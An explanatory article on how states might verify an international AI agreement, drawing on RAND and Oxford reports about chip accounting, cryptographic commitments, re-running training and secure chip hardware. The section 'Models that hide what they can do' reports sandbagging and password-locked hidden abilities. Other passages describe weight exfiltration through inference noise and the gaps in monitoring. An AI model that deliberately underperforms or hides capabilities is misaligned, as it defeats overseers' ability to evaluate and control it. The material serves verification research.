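# Verifying an international agreement on AI: the RAND and Oxford proposals for monitoring and enforcement

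## What verifying an AI agreement means, and who is working on it

Verification of an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is any process by which one party checks whether another is complying. For example, two rival states might agree that neither will train an AI model using more than a stated amount of computation unless it declares the model and submits it to agreed tests. The amount of computation used in training can be counted. No binding agreement of this kind exists, and by October 2026 the United States and China had done little more than agree to talk.

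Before relying on such an agreement, each state would want to know where its rival keeps its AI chips and what they compute. It would also want to know whether a model the rival hands over for testing came out of the declared training or is a milder one made for the test, and whether the rival owns a secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out questions like these and explains why a state would insist on answers. A state that holds back while its rival does not may put itself at a strategic disadvantage without becoming any safer. If the rival's careless development of some system made it easier for terrorists to get weapons of mass destruction, the careful state would still face those terrorists, and it would have weakened its own AI industry.

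Past treaties partly support this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recounts that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verifying it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States therefore demand more checking when they think a cheat could gain more, and they will want a lot of checking if they come to see AI as decisive for military power.

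### The basic terms

Verification detects violations of an agreement, and enforcement is any action to stop, penalise or prevent them. In the nuclear field, different institutions do the two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. When it finds an apparent violation, it refers the case to other states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. Neither job is much use without the other, because a state has little reason to comply if it expects its rival to catch it and do nothing, and a threat of punishment does little if nobody can tell who cheated. The two can overlap, since an AI chip that blocked forbidden work would both verify compliance and enforce it.

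The Prover is the party that must show it complies, and the Verifier is the party that checks. The terms come from computer security. In the example, each state is both Prover and Verifier. Baker and colleagues allow a company to be a Prover, while Harack and colleagues use the term only for states. Either way, the Verifier may be a rival government or an international body. A Prover may well be lying, and Harack and colleagues assume that it follows inspection rules only when it might get caught breaking them.

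Training means creating a model from data, or changing an existing one. Inference means running a finished model to get outputs, as happens each time a chatbot answers a question. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running large models, such as NVIDIA's H100. The rule in the example covers only training, so a state could obey it and still run a permitted model on an enormous scale. Harack and colleagues say inference may now matter much more than it did, partly because "reasoning" models do more of their calculation while answering.

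### Secrets, and things that did not happen

Information that proves compliance may also help a rival. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, citing a 2020 article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, "Why Arms Control Is So Rare". An inspector who visits a military base to look at nuclear weapons also learns about the base's weak points. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. With AI, the exposed material could include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, which is most of what a competitor would need to copy the product. The trade-off gets worse when the information is more sensitive or when a check reveals more than whether a party is complying. It eases if the rival has already learned the same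 things from satellites and spies. A check that revealed only whether a party was complying would in principle involve no trade-off, and much of the technical work on AI verification is an attempt to get close to that.

The Verifier also has secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for whether a model understands biological weapons. The test may itself contain knowledge about such weapons, and a Prover that sees the questions in advance can prepare a dangerous model that passes.

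Baker and colleagues think the locations of AI chips are less sensitive than the contents of a computation. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though such a list could also serve as a list of targets. Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces which depend on AI chips will not want a Verifier to know where all those chips are. The Cold War precedent may be weaker than it looks, because satellites had already revealed some of those arsenals, and disclosing what the other side already knows does little harm. Another country probably already knows where a very large commercial data centre is, but it does not know about a few racks of chips inside a military base.

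It is also hard to prove that something has not happened. A state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it. Harack and colleagues remark that the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. But no single demonstration shows that a state lacks a capability. In the example, one state could let the other inspect every data centre on its list, and the inspectors would still know nothing about a data centre missing from the list.

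To narrow the gap, the Verifier asks the Prover for declarations, which provide definite statements to check, and searches separately for anything they left out. If some necessary ingredient is limited, the Verifier can also subtract what the declared activities use from the total to see how much remains for hidden ones. This works only if the Verifier knows the total, and Harack and colleagues concede that a state might manufacture chips in secret. They answer in part that money and skilled people committed to known production are not available for secret production, so an outsider can still make a rough estimate. Baker and colleagues add a presumption from nuclear inspections, under which the Verifier treats a party that refuses to cooperate as if it were hiding a violation.

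None of this yields certainty, but arms control has never required it. George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, testified in 1988 about the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He backed the treaty because he judged its layers of procedures good enough.

### Why the proposals count chips

The main ingredients of an AI model are data, algorithms, and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with access can copy them onto a drive, and a state would find it extremely difficult to show that no copy exists. To regulate algorithms, a Verifier would have to monitor the people who know them. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Baker and colleagues compared AI resources by how narrowly each serves large-scale AI and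 how much physical space it takes up, two properties that determine how intrusive a check must be.

| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
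| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Chips are the only entry that does well in both columns. Electricity comes closest because power stations are hard to hide, but almost everything uses electricity, and it may be difficult to trace a station's output to each customer.

Compute also lends itself to arithmetic. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the total that a group of chips performs is

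compute = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the largest number of operations that one chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak which the chip achieves in practice, and it falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a state runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days. (Baker and colleagues use about twice that rate for an H100 in one of their own estimates.) Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

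10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the two states had set their threshold at 10^25 FLOP, this run would use about three times that much, and the state would have to declare it. The formula also shows how a state might cheat. Half as many chips running for twice as long give the same total, so capping the size of each data centre would not cap total compute. A state could also declare all 10,000 chips and all 90 days but claim a utilisation of 25 per cent. Its declared total would then be about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the missing 1.2 × 10^25 would be enough to train a second, undeclared model above the threshold. A Verifier who can only count chips would not detect this, so it also needs some independent evidence of utilisation.

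Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale compute use, meaning the calculations that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. They give no exact figure because a slightly smaller cluster can do the same job in slightly more time. A much lower threshold would also cover consumer electronics. A hundred high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s, so a Verifier who wanted to police tens of AI chips would have to make sure that nobody was secretly collecting gaming cards. However, the higher threshold excludes most small-scale uses of a dangerous model.

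A more serious worry is that a fixed amount of compute produces more capability every year, because researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP that covers today's dangerous models may miss equally dangerous ones later. Baker and colleagues accept this. They think it is probably unviable to hold back any particular capability forever, and they want verification to serve the more modest purpose of monitoring the most advanced models, so that governments understand new capabilities and can prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They also accept that compute is a proxy for what states care about. A model below the limit could still cause serious harm, even if two governments had verified perfectly that nobody had trained one above it.

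Harack and colleagues answer the first worry by saying that AI has to run on hardware however the algorithms develop. They are right, but this helps less if the necessary hardware becomes small enough to hide. Still, neither objection provides anything better to count.

### The two research groups

RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, each issued a long report on verifying AI agreements in July 2025. Mauricio Baker of RAND led the RAND report. He designed the method, formulated the framework, conducted the interviews and wrote most of the text. Lennart Heim, then also at RAND, guided and managed the research. Gabriel Kulp of RAND worked particularly on hardware mechanisms, Oliver Marks of the University of Bristol on ways to re-run and measure computations, and Miles Brundage of the AI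 Verification and Evaluation Research Institute on the overall argument.

The researchers wanted to work out how separate checks could compensate for one another's weaknesses, and how engineers might implement each one. They began with the IAEA's practice of checking whether a state's declarations are correct and complete, and adapted it to AI. Then they collected candidate mechanisms from the literature, and repeatedly looked for ways to defeat each one and revised it. They also interviewed 18 experts, asking them to point out errors and omissions or to answer narrower technical questions. RAND released the result as a working paper, before formal peer review.

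The interviews deserve some caution. Baker and colleagues found their interviewees through their own professional networks, among authors they had read, and on the recommendation of earlier interviewees. A large fraction of the computer security experts also said that these scenarios differ from the threats they usually consider, so even very good experts were judging somewhat outside their usual area. In ordinary security work they can trust somebody, perhaps the chip designer or the cloud company. Here a government might have the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user all working together against the Verifier.

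Ben Harack is the corresponding author of the Oxford report, published on 3 July. He studies whether AI could trigger a world war and how to prevent that. He has a background in international relations and semiconductor physics, and spent a decade as a software engineer in Silicon Valley. The second author, Robert Trager, belongs to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The Initiative's *International AI Governance* page lists preventing war as one of three themes, along with sharing the benefits of AI and reducing its risks. In 2023, Trager led a proposal for certifying how states regulate civilian AI. Baker and colleagues note that, because of its civilian focus, the proposal was not designed to withstand a major state determined to evade it. The 2025 report addresses that harder case.

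The Oxford report has 27 authors, including specialists from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It states that individual authors do not necessarily agree with every claim. Its method was looser than RAND's, combining a literature review with informal conversations across disciplines. Harack and colleagues start with the kinds of agreement states might want and ask how one could check each, whereas Baker and colleagues start with the chips.

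They also deliberately choose difficult assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. They are still fairly hopeful, concluding that within a few years states could verify rules on what data centres compute, given serious effort and political will. Baker and colleagues say "eventually" and stress how many of the technologies nobody has yet built or stress-tested. Both are informed estimates, since no such verification system exists.

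The two groups overlap considerably. Brundage is an author of both reports. Onni Aarne, Aaron Scher and Harack, who worked on the Oxford report, gave the RAND team feedback or discussed the work with them. Harack and colleagues in turn thank Baker for a point about building agreements around declarations. Agreement between the reports should therefore count for rather less than two independent opinions.

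Research on verifying AI agreements is recent. In 2020 Brundage and many co-authors surveyed mechanisms for checking claims about AI development. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit made a high-level proposal for verifying rules on large-scale training by monitoring compute, and Baker drew lessons for AI treaties from the verification of nuclear arms control. Akash Wasil and colleagues published an overview in 2024, as did Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Experiments are rarer than proposals, but in 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud demonstrated a protocol for checking the record of how a developer trained a neural network. Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues judged that, as of early 2025, most of the specific engineering problems they listed were getting little or no work. They name two exceptions, both small for an industry whose large projects cost billions. One family of monitoring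 hardware received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and a further $2–10 million was expected for related devices.

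## Checking declared AI work without exposing its secrets

Suppose the state in the earlier example declares that it used 10,000 chips for 90 days to produce one large language model. Its rival wants to know whether the chips really did that. Handing over the code, the data and the finished model would largely answer the question, but no state would agree to it. Letting an inspector watch would help very little, because a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

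Harack and colleagues call the ideal "verifiable confidential computing", which would let the Prover keep its computations secret from everyone else and still prove later, exactly and completely, what they were. They know of no system that achieves this, though they think existing hardware could come close. The overall design below is theirs, and much of the detail on testing the records comes from Baker and colleagues.

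### From training run to verdict

Before the run starts, the Prover writes a training plan containing the training data, the algorithm, settings such as the size of each learning step, and either the starting weights or the source of randomness that will generate them. During the run, the Prover adds snapshots of the model's weights at regular intervals, which engineers usually save anyway in case of a crash. The plan and snapshots together make up the training transcript. The Prover keeps the transcript and gives the Verifier only cryptographic commitments to it.

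A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. Anyone can compute the string from the file, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find another file with the same string. If the Prover hands over the string in March and the file in September, the Verifier can hash the file and check whether the two strings match. The strings will differ if the Prover has changed even one digit in a petabyte of training data.

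A hash alone doesn't hide data that is easy to guess. If the Prover committed only to the number of layers in its model, the Verifier could hash every number up to a thousand and see which one matched. The Prover therefore attaches a long random string to the data before hashing, and later reveals the string along with the data.

A matching hash proves that the record has not changed since March, but a Prover that made its own commitments could have committed to a false record. In the Oxford design, hardware that both sides have checked makes the commitments during the run. This hardware is either within the AI chips or on the connections between machines.

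Later, an encrypted copy of the transcript goes to a neutral data centre, which the parties build and secure together to test secret data. Neither party can take the data out, and only the test results leave the centre. Machines there decrypt the transcript, hash it again and compare the result with the commitments the Verifier already holds. If everything matches, they test whether the plan obeyed the rules, whether the transcript leads to the finished model, and whether the model has the required properties.

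Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" that would let the Verifier trust the results while protecting the Prover's secrets. The Verifier would supply, guard and operate the computers, and the Prover would control everything around them. The Prover would block wires and radio signals, perhaps with a large metal cage, check what appears on the screens, and make sure that operators carry no storage devices out. Harack and colleagues add that the machines could use keys from both parties to encrypt anything that leaves, so that neither party could read it alone. The parties could also cut the building off from all networks and deliver encrypted drives and their keys separately. A verdict could then leave the building by some very simple means, such as a flag that both sides watch from far outside.

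Isolation makes the building harder for the parties to monitor, because monitoring equipment also has to send information out. Ordinary data centres are not secure enough to use instead. Harack and colleagues say nobody believes that any current civilian AI data centre could resist a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. They say reaching that level of security would take years of intense work.

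Releasing only a pass or fail protects the model well. Each verdict is one bit, so a thousand verdicts come to 125 bytes, whereas a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes. Nobody can steal the model that way, though a few bits may be enough to reveal a particular military secret.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for the building. It is a mathematical proof that shows the Verifier that a statement is true without revealing any of the data behind it. Harack and colleagues consider such proofs potentially ideal, but they require an enormous amount of computing, and it is unclear whether the Verifier could use them to answer most of the questions that an AI agreement would raise.

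The Verifier can run checks before, during and after training. Checking the training plan first could stop a forbidden run before it starts, if the chips stay locked until the plan passes. Checks during training could catch a dangerous ability as it emerges, but they have to be automatic and quick, and use little computing power. If they run on the Prover's machines, the Prover has a better chance of extracting the test questions. Checks after training can be far more thorough, but they come too late to prevent the model from being created.

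### Running parts of the work again

A transcript can match its commitments and still describe training that never took place, for example because someone found a way round the hardware. The Verifier therefore re-executes part of the declared computation and checks whether it gets the recorded result. Running the code on one snapshot and the next portion of data should produce the following snapshot. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the Verifier picks pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random and repeats only the training between them.

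The method goes back to proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to let a developer show that it had done the work of training a model. Shavit built his 2023 proposal around the same idea and added a requirement that the re-run match values the chips would log securely. Baker and colleagues extend the method to inference and other programs, and add many more checks on the record.

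Suppose the Prover saves a snapshot about every 13 minutes, which divides the 90 days into 10,000 segments. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the Verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Each check misses with probability 1 − f, and the Verifier fails only if every check misses. With f = 1 per cent and n = 300, the chance that all of them miss is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, so the Verifier succeeds about 95 per cent of the time after repeating only 3 per cent of the run. Repeating that much would still take a neutral data centre with 1,000 chips of the same kind 27 days.

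More frequent snapshots would reduce the computation needed for each check without adding many checks, because the number of checks depends on f and hardly at all on the number of segments. But they would need more storage. If a snapshot takes up 5 terabytes, 10,000 of them take up 50 petabytes, which costs about $2.3 million at the drive price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates. Storing ten times as many would cost about $23 million, roughly half the cost of the training run at $2 per chip-hour.

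The formula assumes that the Prover cannot predict or influence which segments the Verifier chooses, so the Verifier must choose them after receiving the commitments. It also assumes that a false segment always fails its check. If a check detects a false segment only half the time, 300 checks have about a 78 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

Most importantly, it assumes that there are enough false segments to find. If only 0.1 per cent are false, 300 checks find one about 26 per cent of the time, and the Verifier would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. A serious deception may involve very few false segments. Baker and colleagues discuss a Prover that joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one run, so that every segment except the joins is genuine. With a single join among 10,000 segments, 300 random checks have a 3 per cent chance of finding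 it. They propose running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights, and keeping the more compute-intensive re-runs for a sample.

Sampling is also a poor way to show that a run contained no forbidden data. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one about 100 per cent. A ban on training with a small collection of dangerous biology papers is harder to check because it applies to all of the data.

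### Ruling out a convincing fake

Even a perfect re-run does not prove that the declared training took place, because a forger may be able to construct a transcript that reproduces correctly although the real training went differently. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's 2023 protocol distinguishes two requirements for a transcript. It is faithful if running it gives the claimed results, and unique if nobody could in practice have produced it except by doing the declared work. Re-execution tests only faithfulness, so to test uniqueness the Verifier needs further constraints that a genuine run meets easily and a forged one does not.

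The strongest constraints are random starting weights and a random order of the training data, both drawn from a source the Verifier can check. A forger needs to control one or the other to steer a model towards weights chosen in advance, and any forgery that depends on a carefully arranged sequence of data fails once the order is random. Models also partly memorise what they have just seen, so a snapshot should do noticeably better on the data declared for the most recent steps. If it does not, the Prover may not have used that data. Choi and colleagues supported these checks with experiments, and in some of their training runs the random variation between repeats was small compared with the signs of cheating.

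Baker and colleagues collect more than a dozen possible constraints. For example, if the Verifier has accounted for nearly all the Prover's chips, the Prover has little computing power left for making a fake. The performance of successive snapshots should also improve roughly in line with known trends, though those trends are imprecise.

The code itself could be dishonest. A program might go through the motions of training while really copying in weights prepared elsewhere. Baker and colleagues would therefore require the Prover to submit code in a fixed form that matches how neural networks learn:

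g_i = ∇_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

W_i is the weights at step i, X_i is the data used at that step, f is the model's calculation, and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The gradient g_i gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and u is a short rule for turning the gradients so far into a change of weights. The Verifier runs each part separately and can replace the part that computes the gradient with its own version. This leaves the Prover very little room to hide anything outside f and L, so the Verifier can concentrate on those two. Honest engineers may have to write a second, slower copy of their code to fit this form.

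The Verifier could check data by tracing a sample to its origin, comparing its statistics with those of ordinary text, or using a trained AI model to flag anything suspicious. Synthetic data makes all of these checks harder, because a Prover might generate it for a hidden purpose.

Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear which constraints would suffice. The checks are rules of thumb that have had only limited testing, and somebody may invent a forgery that passes them all. Checking is especially difficult when the model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. Nobody can shuffle data that does not yet exist, so the Verifier loses one of its two strongest constraints and has to check how the data was generated instead. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning has become a large part of how companies train reasoning models.

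### When the same model gives different numbers

For inference, the Verifier reruns the declared model on a random sample of prompts. Even a seemingly harmless substitution matters, because a Prover that declared a large model but answered with one needing half the computation would have half its chip time free for something else.

An honest re-run may not give identical results, because computers store most numbers in these models to a limited number of digits and round after each step. Suppose a computer rounds to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts on the left, it gets 1,004, rounds to 1,000, adds 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that can vary with the type of chip and even from one run to the next. The differences are tiny, but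 they can change which word the model picks next when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then be quite different.

Baker and colleagues find six causes of variation and a way to remove each.

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The program picks words partly at random | Record the starting value of the random number generator and use it again |
| In some models, other users' requests in the same batch affect which part of the model handles a request | Re-run the whole batch |
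| Rounding depends on the order of addition | Use whole-number arithmetic, or systems with a fixed order |
| Numbers that exceed the allowed range cause different results | Use an overflow rule for which order does not matter |
| Two systems round differently | Agree on one rounding procedure |
| The hardware makes a rare error | Repeat any calculation that shows a large discrepancy |

They conclude that exactly repeatable inference looks feasible. Google DeepMind even trained the first Gemini model on fully deterministic systems, using its own chips. On NVIDIA's chips, a fixed order of operations tends to reduce speed, and converting a model to whole numbers brings no speed advantage on an H100 if the model was trained in an 8-bit format. A state might well consider these drawbacks minor, but companies that serve millions of users have so far had little reason to accept them.

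The alternative is to accept the noise and measure it, which *DiFR* (2025) does with a statistical test. The model's provider and the Verifier agree on a full specification: the weights, the numerical precision, the settings for choosing words and the starting value for the random numbers. The Verifier then feeds each prompt and its recorded answer through its own copy of the model and scores how far the answer departs from what that copy predicts. It uses these scores to test whether ordinary numerical noise explains every discrepancy or the provider used different weights, cruder arithmetic or different settings. Because the Verifier's copy reads the recorded answer instead of writing its own, an early difference does not make the rest of the answer diverge.

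The Verifier still has to decide how much discrepancy to tolerate. A higher tolerance reduces the risk of false accusations but makes cheating harder to detect. Under the sampling formula, if honest work fails a single check 1 per cent of the time, an honest Prover that faces 300 checks has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent requires an error rate of about one in 6,000 per check. Rerunning suspicious cases helps when the discrepancy varies from run to run, but not when it comes from a consistent difference between two types of chip.

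Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, examined how an attacker who controls an inference server might use legitimate variation in a model's answers to smuggle out its weights. They developed two ways of estimating how much variation is legitimate, so that a Verifier can flag answers outside that range. They tested the method on several open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and report strong protection at minimal extra cost to the provider. This matters for treaties because the better a Verifier understands legitimate variation, the less data a cheater can hide in it. However, they assume the provider wants to catch the attacker, whereas a provider under a treaty could be the one cheating and might have built the model to make that easier. Leading models are also probably much larger than the ones they tested.

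If a Verifier monitors a server for months, checking the figures repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look suspicious, it will eventually accuse an honest operator by chance. Anytime-valid methods control the rate of false alarms no matter how often the Verifier checks or when it stops. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies these methods to detecting the theft of model weights.

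In May 2026 the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), lists recomputation, confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs among the topics.

Checking inference also means storing users' prompts, which Baker and colleagues estimate adds on the order of 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing the data. Some prompts contain medical records or state secrets. To limit their exposure, the Prover could keep records for only a few days, or large customers could hold their own. The Prover could also send the Verifier a hash of every exchange, let the Verifier pick some at random without knowing what they contain, and delete its records of the rest.

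### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Once the Verifier knows that a model came from the declared run, it may want to test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists the main difficulties as making sure the parties test the right model, keeping the process secure for both of them, and having tests that work. Commitments help with the first difficulty. If the hash of the model on the test machine matches the hash of the model that came out of training, or of the one serving users, the Prover has not swapped in a less dangerous version.

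The Prover supplies its model in encrypted form, and the Verifier encrypts its questions. Both read the program that will run the model on the questions, and the hardware runs only that program. This is one use of confidential computing, which NVIDIA and others already offer in some chips. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation. The pilot shows that confidential evaluation can work between willing parties, but rival states would need much greater confidence in the chips.

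The Prover can read the program but cannot see the questions, so it cannot check what they might reveal. Baker and colleagues suggest that the program could let the questions run the model but not read its weights, and could release only a pass or a fail. Harack and colleagues show why this may not be enough. The Verifier might test whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and could learn from the pass or fail which camouflage to use in a war.

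Somebody therefore has to check the secret test, and perhaps somebody else has to check that check. Harack and colleagues suggest several ways to make abuse riskier, though they do not claim to solve the problem. Experts from neutral states could look at the hidden questions. The parties could publish programs that check whether a secret test fits its stated purpose, although a determined test writer could design around them. The parties could also replace part of the secret test with an open equivalent and see whether the results change sharply.

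A stronger version uses commitments again. The side that wrote the test states its purpose and commits to its contents before learning how the test will be checked. If that side misdescribed the test, it must either fail or refuse a clearly reasonable check. But each surprise check works only once, because afterwards everyone can prepare for it.

The Prover can refuse any test that it thinks would expose too much. If there is no penalty for refusing, a cheating state will refuse the tests that would catch it. But treating refusal as a sign of guilt may force an honest state to choose between coming under suspicion and giving up a real secret. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to go back and forth, proposing different ways to show compliance, and say that it is unclear where this would end.

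Harack and colleagues keep human assessors as a last resort. A person can notice what an automatic test misses, but nobody can erase what they remember afterwards. Assessors might have to agree not to work for any state or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues think would usually be unworkable. Microsoft and Huawei offer less restrictive precedents, having let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

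### Models that hide what they can do

Secure testing is of limited use if the tests are poor, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluation is at an early stage. A test may miss a dangerous ability, and users often discover new abilities months after a model's release. A test result is therefore a lower limit on what a model can do, but a treaty usually needs an upper limit.

A dishonest Prover would make this worse on purpose. Teun van der Weij and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test. Harack and colleagues describe a model that shows a forbidden ability only when given a secret password. Testers normally look for hidden abilities by trying many prompts or by training the model a little further to strengthen any trace of the ability. If the password protection is good enough, there may be no trace to strengthen.

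The Verifier can also look for signs of the lock in the training transcript, because someone must have added it during training. Harack and colleagues do not know whether adding it would take an unusual algorithm, which inspectors might spot, or only a subtle change to the data, which they might miss. They also do not know whether skilled people with access to everything would find the lock.

One suggestion is to estimate how capable the declared model should be without querying it. The Verifier uses the declared algorithm to train small models on data it knows to be clean, measures how their performance grows with compute, and extrapolates to the full-sized model. If the declared model does much worse than this estimate, the Prover would have to explain the gap. This check could expose a model whose general ability is being hidden, but it seems less likely to expose one that performs normally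 except for a single hidden skill.

Other evasions are possible because each model is tested on its own. A Prover might connect several models, each of which passes, into a more capable system. It might also use an existing model to write training data for a new one, which could become more capable than one would expect from its ordinary-looking algorithm and compute budget. Tracing the source of all such data would require tracking the output of every large model, which Harack and colleagues regard as probably infeasible.

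If tests cannot set an upper limit, states could instead forbid models above a certain size, set well below the smallest that anyone thinks dangerous. That would rule out many useful models, and states would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved. Harack and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require algorithms to undergo tests invented later. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about stored programs. A Prover that could evade every test available today would then have to count on no test developed in the next ten years exposing it.

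## Security features built into AI chips

All of these tests require the Verifier to have a true record of what the Prover's chips did. The most direct way to get one is for the chips to log their own work and sign the logs, using security features that phones, servers and some AI chips already have in some form.

### Secure boot and attestation

These features depend on digital signatures. A device that signs messages has a private key, which must stay secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The device uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

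A chip with secure boot typically contains its own private key, a public key belonging to whoever approves its software, and a short startup program that nobody can rewrite. When the chip powers on, the startup program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it. That piece checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. The chip stops if a signature is wrong, so it runs only approved system software, which controls what the chip does afterwards.

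Secure boot restricts the chip but tells an outsider nothing. For that the chip needs remote attestation, which works as follows:

1. The Verifier sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and puts the hashes in a report with the random number.
3. The chip signs the report with its private key.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and the random number, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

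The random number prevents the Prover from passing off an old report as new. A valid report shows that something with the chip's private key produced it after the Verifier sent the number. The Verifier can conclude that the chip was running approved software only if the circuits that measure the software work as described and nobody has copied the key. Even then, it cannot conclude that the software has no flaws or that the chip did any particular job.

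The report also describes only a single moment, so the Prover might load different software a minute later. Baker and colleagues suggest an irreversible hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware. Harack and colleagues suggest that the Verifier repeat the exchange every few seconds, leaving the Prover little time to change anything. A missed reply would be only weak evidence of cheating, because AI chips often break down.

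The chip's maker normally decides which software to approve. A Verifier that does not trust the maker would want to approve the software itself, and Baker and colleagues think the parties could transfer that power by revoking the maker's key. Many chips also let their owner turn off secure boot. Under a treaty, the parties would have to remove that option, or at least make sure nobody could use it without leaving a trace.

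### Confidential computing and the chips that have it

Confidential computing adds a protected area of hardware whose contents stay encrypted to everyone outside it, including the machine's operator. In the secret test described earlier, the Prover supplies an encrypted model and the Verifier supplies encrypted questions. The chip first attests that it has loaded the agreed test program. Each side checks that the attested hash matches that of the program it has read before sending the key to its own data, encrypted so that only that chip can open it. The chip then decrypts the model and questions inside the protected area, runs the program and signs the result. According to Lawfare, participants in the British pilot with Anthropic inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

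Ordinary server processors from Intel and AMD already support confidential computing, which runs programs in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Tencent rent out virtual machines protected this way. Among AI chips, NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its successor Blackwell support confidential computing. By mid-2025 Huawei, Graphcore and Google had also built their own versions or announced plans to. Older chips such as NVIDIA's A100 lack it.

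Large models run on many chips at once, so the links between chips need protection too. Harack and colleagues say most AI hardware cannot encrypt its fastest links. NVIDIA advertised Blackwell as capable of confidential computing across large groups of chips at close to normal speed, but Harack and colleagues call for more research on the actual slowdown. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing usable today, at limited scale, for computations that are not very sensitive, but not yet for the most sensitive ones.

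### Certificates for each job

Attestation establishes which system software is running. Baker and colleagues propose that this software produce a "workload certificate", a signed record of how the chips arrived at a result. When the state in the earlier example loads the job for its 90-day training run, it would declare whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data or the users' prompts. It would not need to declare the code separately, because it has to load the code anyway.

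The system software then checks the declaration against what the chips do. It has to examine the traffic inside the cluster, not just what enters and leaves, because a Prover could generate training data internally or disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless output. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly pool their results to keep their copies of the model synchronized, so the data declared as weights should be involved in those exchanges.

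At the end of training, the chips sign a certificate linking the model to the code and data that produced it. An inference certificate links an answer to a model and a prompt. The system software can also run a required safety test and certify the result. If the parties prefer to run the test elsewhere, the chips can certify a log, which the Verifier tests later through confidential computing or in a neutral data centre.

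A Prover could still hand over the certificates for its legal work and delete the rest. To prevent this, each chip could count the certificates it issues and keep the count in storage that only the system software can change. The Verifier would ask for this count and compare it with the number of certificates it has received. It would again send a random number with its request, so that the Prover could not reuse an old answer.

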